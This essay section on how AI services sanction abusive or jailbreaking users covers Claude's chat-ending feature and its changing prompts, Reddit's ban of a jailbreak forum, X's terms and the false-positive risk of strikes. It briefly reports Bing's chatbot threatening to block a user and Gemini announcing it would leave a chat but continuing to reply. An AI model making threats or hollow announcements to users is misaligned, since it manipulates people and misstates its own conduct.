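Anthropic's later documents, several of which are system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message), describe the feature differently. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page, reproduces the English prompt of 9 June. Under that prompt, Claude could end a chat "when being mistreated", after one warning. This looks like a lower bar than the "extreme edge cases" of 2025. Claude was also supposed to accept a user's goodbye without asking them to stay, unlike many of the companion characters described earlier.

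Willison found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the passage about ending chats had disappeared by September. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced it with advice that Claude needn't apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude or become submissive when they are abusive. When Willison asked the model about the feature, it replied that it would redirect the user several times, give a warning that named the problem, and end the chat only if the abuse continued. It added that these rules came from instructions Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison believed this, but the model's account is weaker evidence than a statement from the company, because models can be wrong about their own instructions.

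It is therefore hard to say which models have the feature now. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic mentions only "some Claude models". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a prompt dated 9 November that doesn't mention ending chats, but if Fable 5.1's answer was accurate, a model can have the feature even if its published prompt doesn't mention it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published figures on how often Claude ends a chat, how many of those users start another, or how many endings are mistakes. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the feature reduces abuse.

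### Whether an ended chat becomes a trophy

There is little evidence that people collect ended chats as trophies, though these chats could appeal to them because they are rare, unmistakable and easy to screenshot. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying to make Claude end a chat, but it "just kept chatting". One journalist's failed attempt doesn't show that other people want to try, or that they would also fail.

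In 2023, Bing's chatbot told Ben Thompson that it would end their conversation and block him, and he was delighted. The threat was a long, personal reproach from a character he had found fascinating, which probably explains much of its appeal.

The stock reply that soon ended Bing's conversations was much duller. It angered some users, but few seem to have boasted of receiving it, which suggests that people are less inclined to show off a dull ending. However, Microsoft introduced several restrictions at about the same time, and some people tried to bring the old personality back.

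Claude's endings are probably closer to the stock reply, since the June prompt included an instruction to stay polite even when users were abusive. Anyone can also get a genuine screenshot of a closed chat just by asking Claude to end one, so the screenshot is weak evidence unless it includes the argument beforehand.

A warning gives careless users a chance to stop, but it could make an ending more attractive to users who want one, because they learn from it that one more insult may be enough. The alternative, closing the chat without notice, would be unfair to people who didn't realise they had done anything wrong.

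Another risk is that a chatbot says it is leaving, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Guey and colleagues' test, and then keeps responding. If it answers the user's next message normally, the announcement was an empty threat, and the user can provoke another one without consequence.

### What each measure costs the user

According to the inequality in the second section, people stop trying when the burden of an attempt outweighs what they expect to gain from it. Some sanctions add much more to that burden than others.

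| Measure | What the user loses | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing all rewordings in one chat | The chance to retry there | Start a new chat |
| Ending the chat | That chat, or its latest part | Start a new chat or edit a message |
| Giving a strike | Nothing yet, but a ban is closer | Use another account |
| Imposing a cooling-off period | Hours or days of access | Use another account |
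| Closing the account | Chat history, saved characters, perhaps a subscription | Open a new account |
| Closing a forum | An audience and an archive of prompts | Join another forum |

The mildest measure in the table is a rule in Fable 5.1's prompt. Once Claude has declined to reproduce a song's lyrics, it should keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. If the model follows this rule, retrying in the same chat won't work, but the user can still ask for other things or try again in a new chat.

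Suppose a user is prepared to make 20 attempts, as in the earlier example. If every failure ends the chat and a new one takes ten seconds to start, the restarts add about three minutes in total. If every third failure instead locks the user out for a day, the 20 attempts take a week. Many people would lose interest by then, although someone with seven accounts could finish in an evening.

Lockouts also looked promising in the Gandalf experiment, but people determined to misuse a real product have more reason than Gandalf's players to open a second account.

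The harm from losing an account varies even more between users. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could lose something they think of as a relationship, while someone who opened a free account that morning to insult the chatbot would lose almost nothing. So a ban may be hardest on attached users who lose their temper once. A company can make new accounts harder to get by asking for a phone number or payment card, but this would also put off people who want privacy, such as the teenager in an earlier section who left a platform that asked for a face scan.

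### Closing a forum and changing the rules

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that visitors saw a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. This reason is puzzling because the forum was known for getting round the safety filters of other companies' chatbots. Some people speculated that its prompts might have affected Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies. A user on X complained that Reddit had given the forum no warning.

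The notice doesn't identify the posts that broke the rule, so other forums can't learn much from it about what to avoid. Without that detail, people may also speculate, as they did while OpenAI stayed silent about why ChatGPT wouldn't say "David Mayer".

X announced new terms in the same week, to take effect on 15 January 2026. According to PiunikaWeb, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator noticed that the terms prohibited "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls, and users who broke this rule could lose their accounts. Prompt engineering ordinarily means wording a request carefully, so without the reference to safety controls, the rule could apply to almost anyone who uses Grok.

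X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), is vaguer. It mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and makes users responsible for their prompts and the outputs, but doesn't refer to jailbreaking by name. A user who read only this summary would probably not realise that they could lose their account for jailbreaking. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), which summarises the terms in force since October, mentions no change to these prohibitions. It isn't clear how often X enforces them.

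PiunikaWeb describes the two measures, along with GitHub's removal of some repositories, as "what looks like a coordinated effort". The article's evidence is that they happened at about the same time, but the companies could easily have acted independently.

The article also reports that former members of the Reddit forum were filling Discord servers and moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It doesn't name any servers or give the number of people who moved. The figure of 229,000 is a poor estimate of how many people lost an active community, because people often join a forum, read a few posts and never return.

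Research on earlier Reddit bans suggests that some users move to another site when their forum is banned, but many don't. In 2017, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's closure of two hateful forums. More of the forums' users left Reddit than normally would have, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. In 2021, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two banned communities that had set up their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one of them the remaining users' posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

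Jailbreakers may be different, because a few skilled people can supply prompts to everyone else. If a ban drove away nine-tenths of a forum's members but those few regrouped on Discord, they could produce as many new jailbreaks as before. But casual users would have a harder time finding the prompts, and people who had never thought of jailbreaking would be less likely to come across the idea. Players who post for applause would also have a smaller audience.

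### Blocking without replying

In February 2026, an AI agent called Penny, which posts on the social network Bluesky, received a large amount of abuse. According to its operator, it blocked the abusers without saying anything to them.

Penny's silent block is close to the opposite of Mitsuku's comebacks. Abusers got no joke, plea or angry speech to share, and couldn't reach Penny again by opening a new chat. The block also resembles the Osaka robot's escape from children, except that Penny didn't have to stop what it was doing. A silent block can still be rewarding, though, since a blocked person can find out and boast about it.

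One operator's account can't prove that Penny's silence reduced the abuse, because there was no second Penny that answered back. Floods of abuse on social media often end when people get bored, so any fall in abuse after the blocks might have happened anyway. The operator also couldn't easily tell whether blocked people returned under other names or moved on to a different target.

### Mistakes, crises and lost customers

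The most obvious objection to sanctions is that they punish innocent people, because software that detects abuse makes many mistakes. If every match with Zeng and colleagues' list of hostile phrases had triggered a strike, most strikes would have been for harmless messages.

Mistakes also add up for people who use a service a lot. Suppose a detector wrongly gives a strike in 1% of harmless conversations, and three strikes bring a ban. Someone who has 300 harmless conversations a year would have about a 58% chance of being banned within the year. If strikes expired at the end of each month, the chance would fall to about 2%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but a nurse or crime writer whose ordinary work sets off the detector would get strikes much faster.

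A company can keep the consequences mild when its evidence of abuse is weak. Anthropic does something similar with its Fable models: when its safeguards detect a request on a sensitive topic such as cybersecurity, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic says it set these safeguards cautiously and that they catch some harmless requests, but they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A person affected by mistake still gets a reply from a capable model. Closing accounts based on the same detector would be intolerable. Before taking severe measures, a company can require repeated abuse and have a person check the case, and it can let the user appeal, although these steps cost money.

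The objection about people in crisis is harder to answer. Someone in despair may swear at a chatbot, and a closed chat could feel like abandonment. Some of the people Tang and colleagues studied felt abandoned even by a refusal. Anthropic's exception covers people at imminent risk, but Claude has to recognise the risk from text, and a person who is frightened or ashamed may not mention it. The exception is also missing from the part of the June 2026 prompt about ending chats, although unpublished instructions may have included it.

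Abusers could exploit the exception by pretending to be suicidal, but it is probably still worth keeping, because Claude would do less harm by mistakenly leaving an abusive chat open than by disbelieving someone in danger and cutting off a source of help. A platform that suspends an account could reduce the risk to people in danger by leaving the user a way to reach emergency resources.

Broad rules against jailbreaking can also punish researchers and satirists. Someone testing whether Grok gives dangerous advice has to try to override its safety controls, and a comedian who tricks it into something absurd may do the same. Closing a public forum also removes a place where developers could learn about flaws. Companies can point to official bounties as a legitimate route for researchers, but these help specialists who qualify, not the comedian or a researcher who wants to publish results the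 company would rather keep private.

Ending a chat does less harm than closing an account when the user is a researcher or a satirist. The researcher can note the result and open another chat, and the satirist may even get better material. Because users can start again, ending a chat is a weak measure against determined provokers, but it is safer to use when a user's purpose is unclear.

Sanctions can cost a company money, as Mitsuku's bans did. A language model's operator might mind less, because every message uses computing power and an abusive user on a free plan could cost more than he brings in. But a company whose companion app earns money from advertising or extra messages may profit from a user who argues with a character for hours, and it has little financial reason to ban him unless he drives others away.
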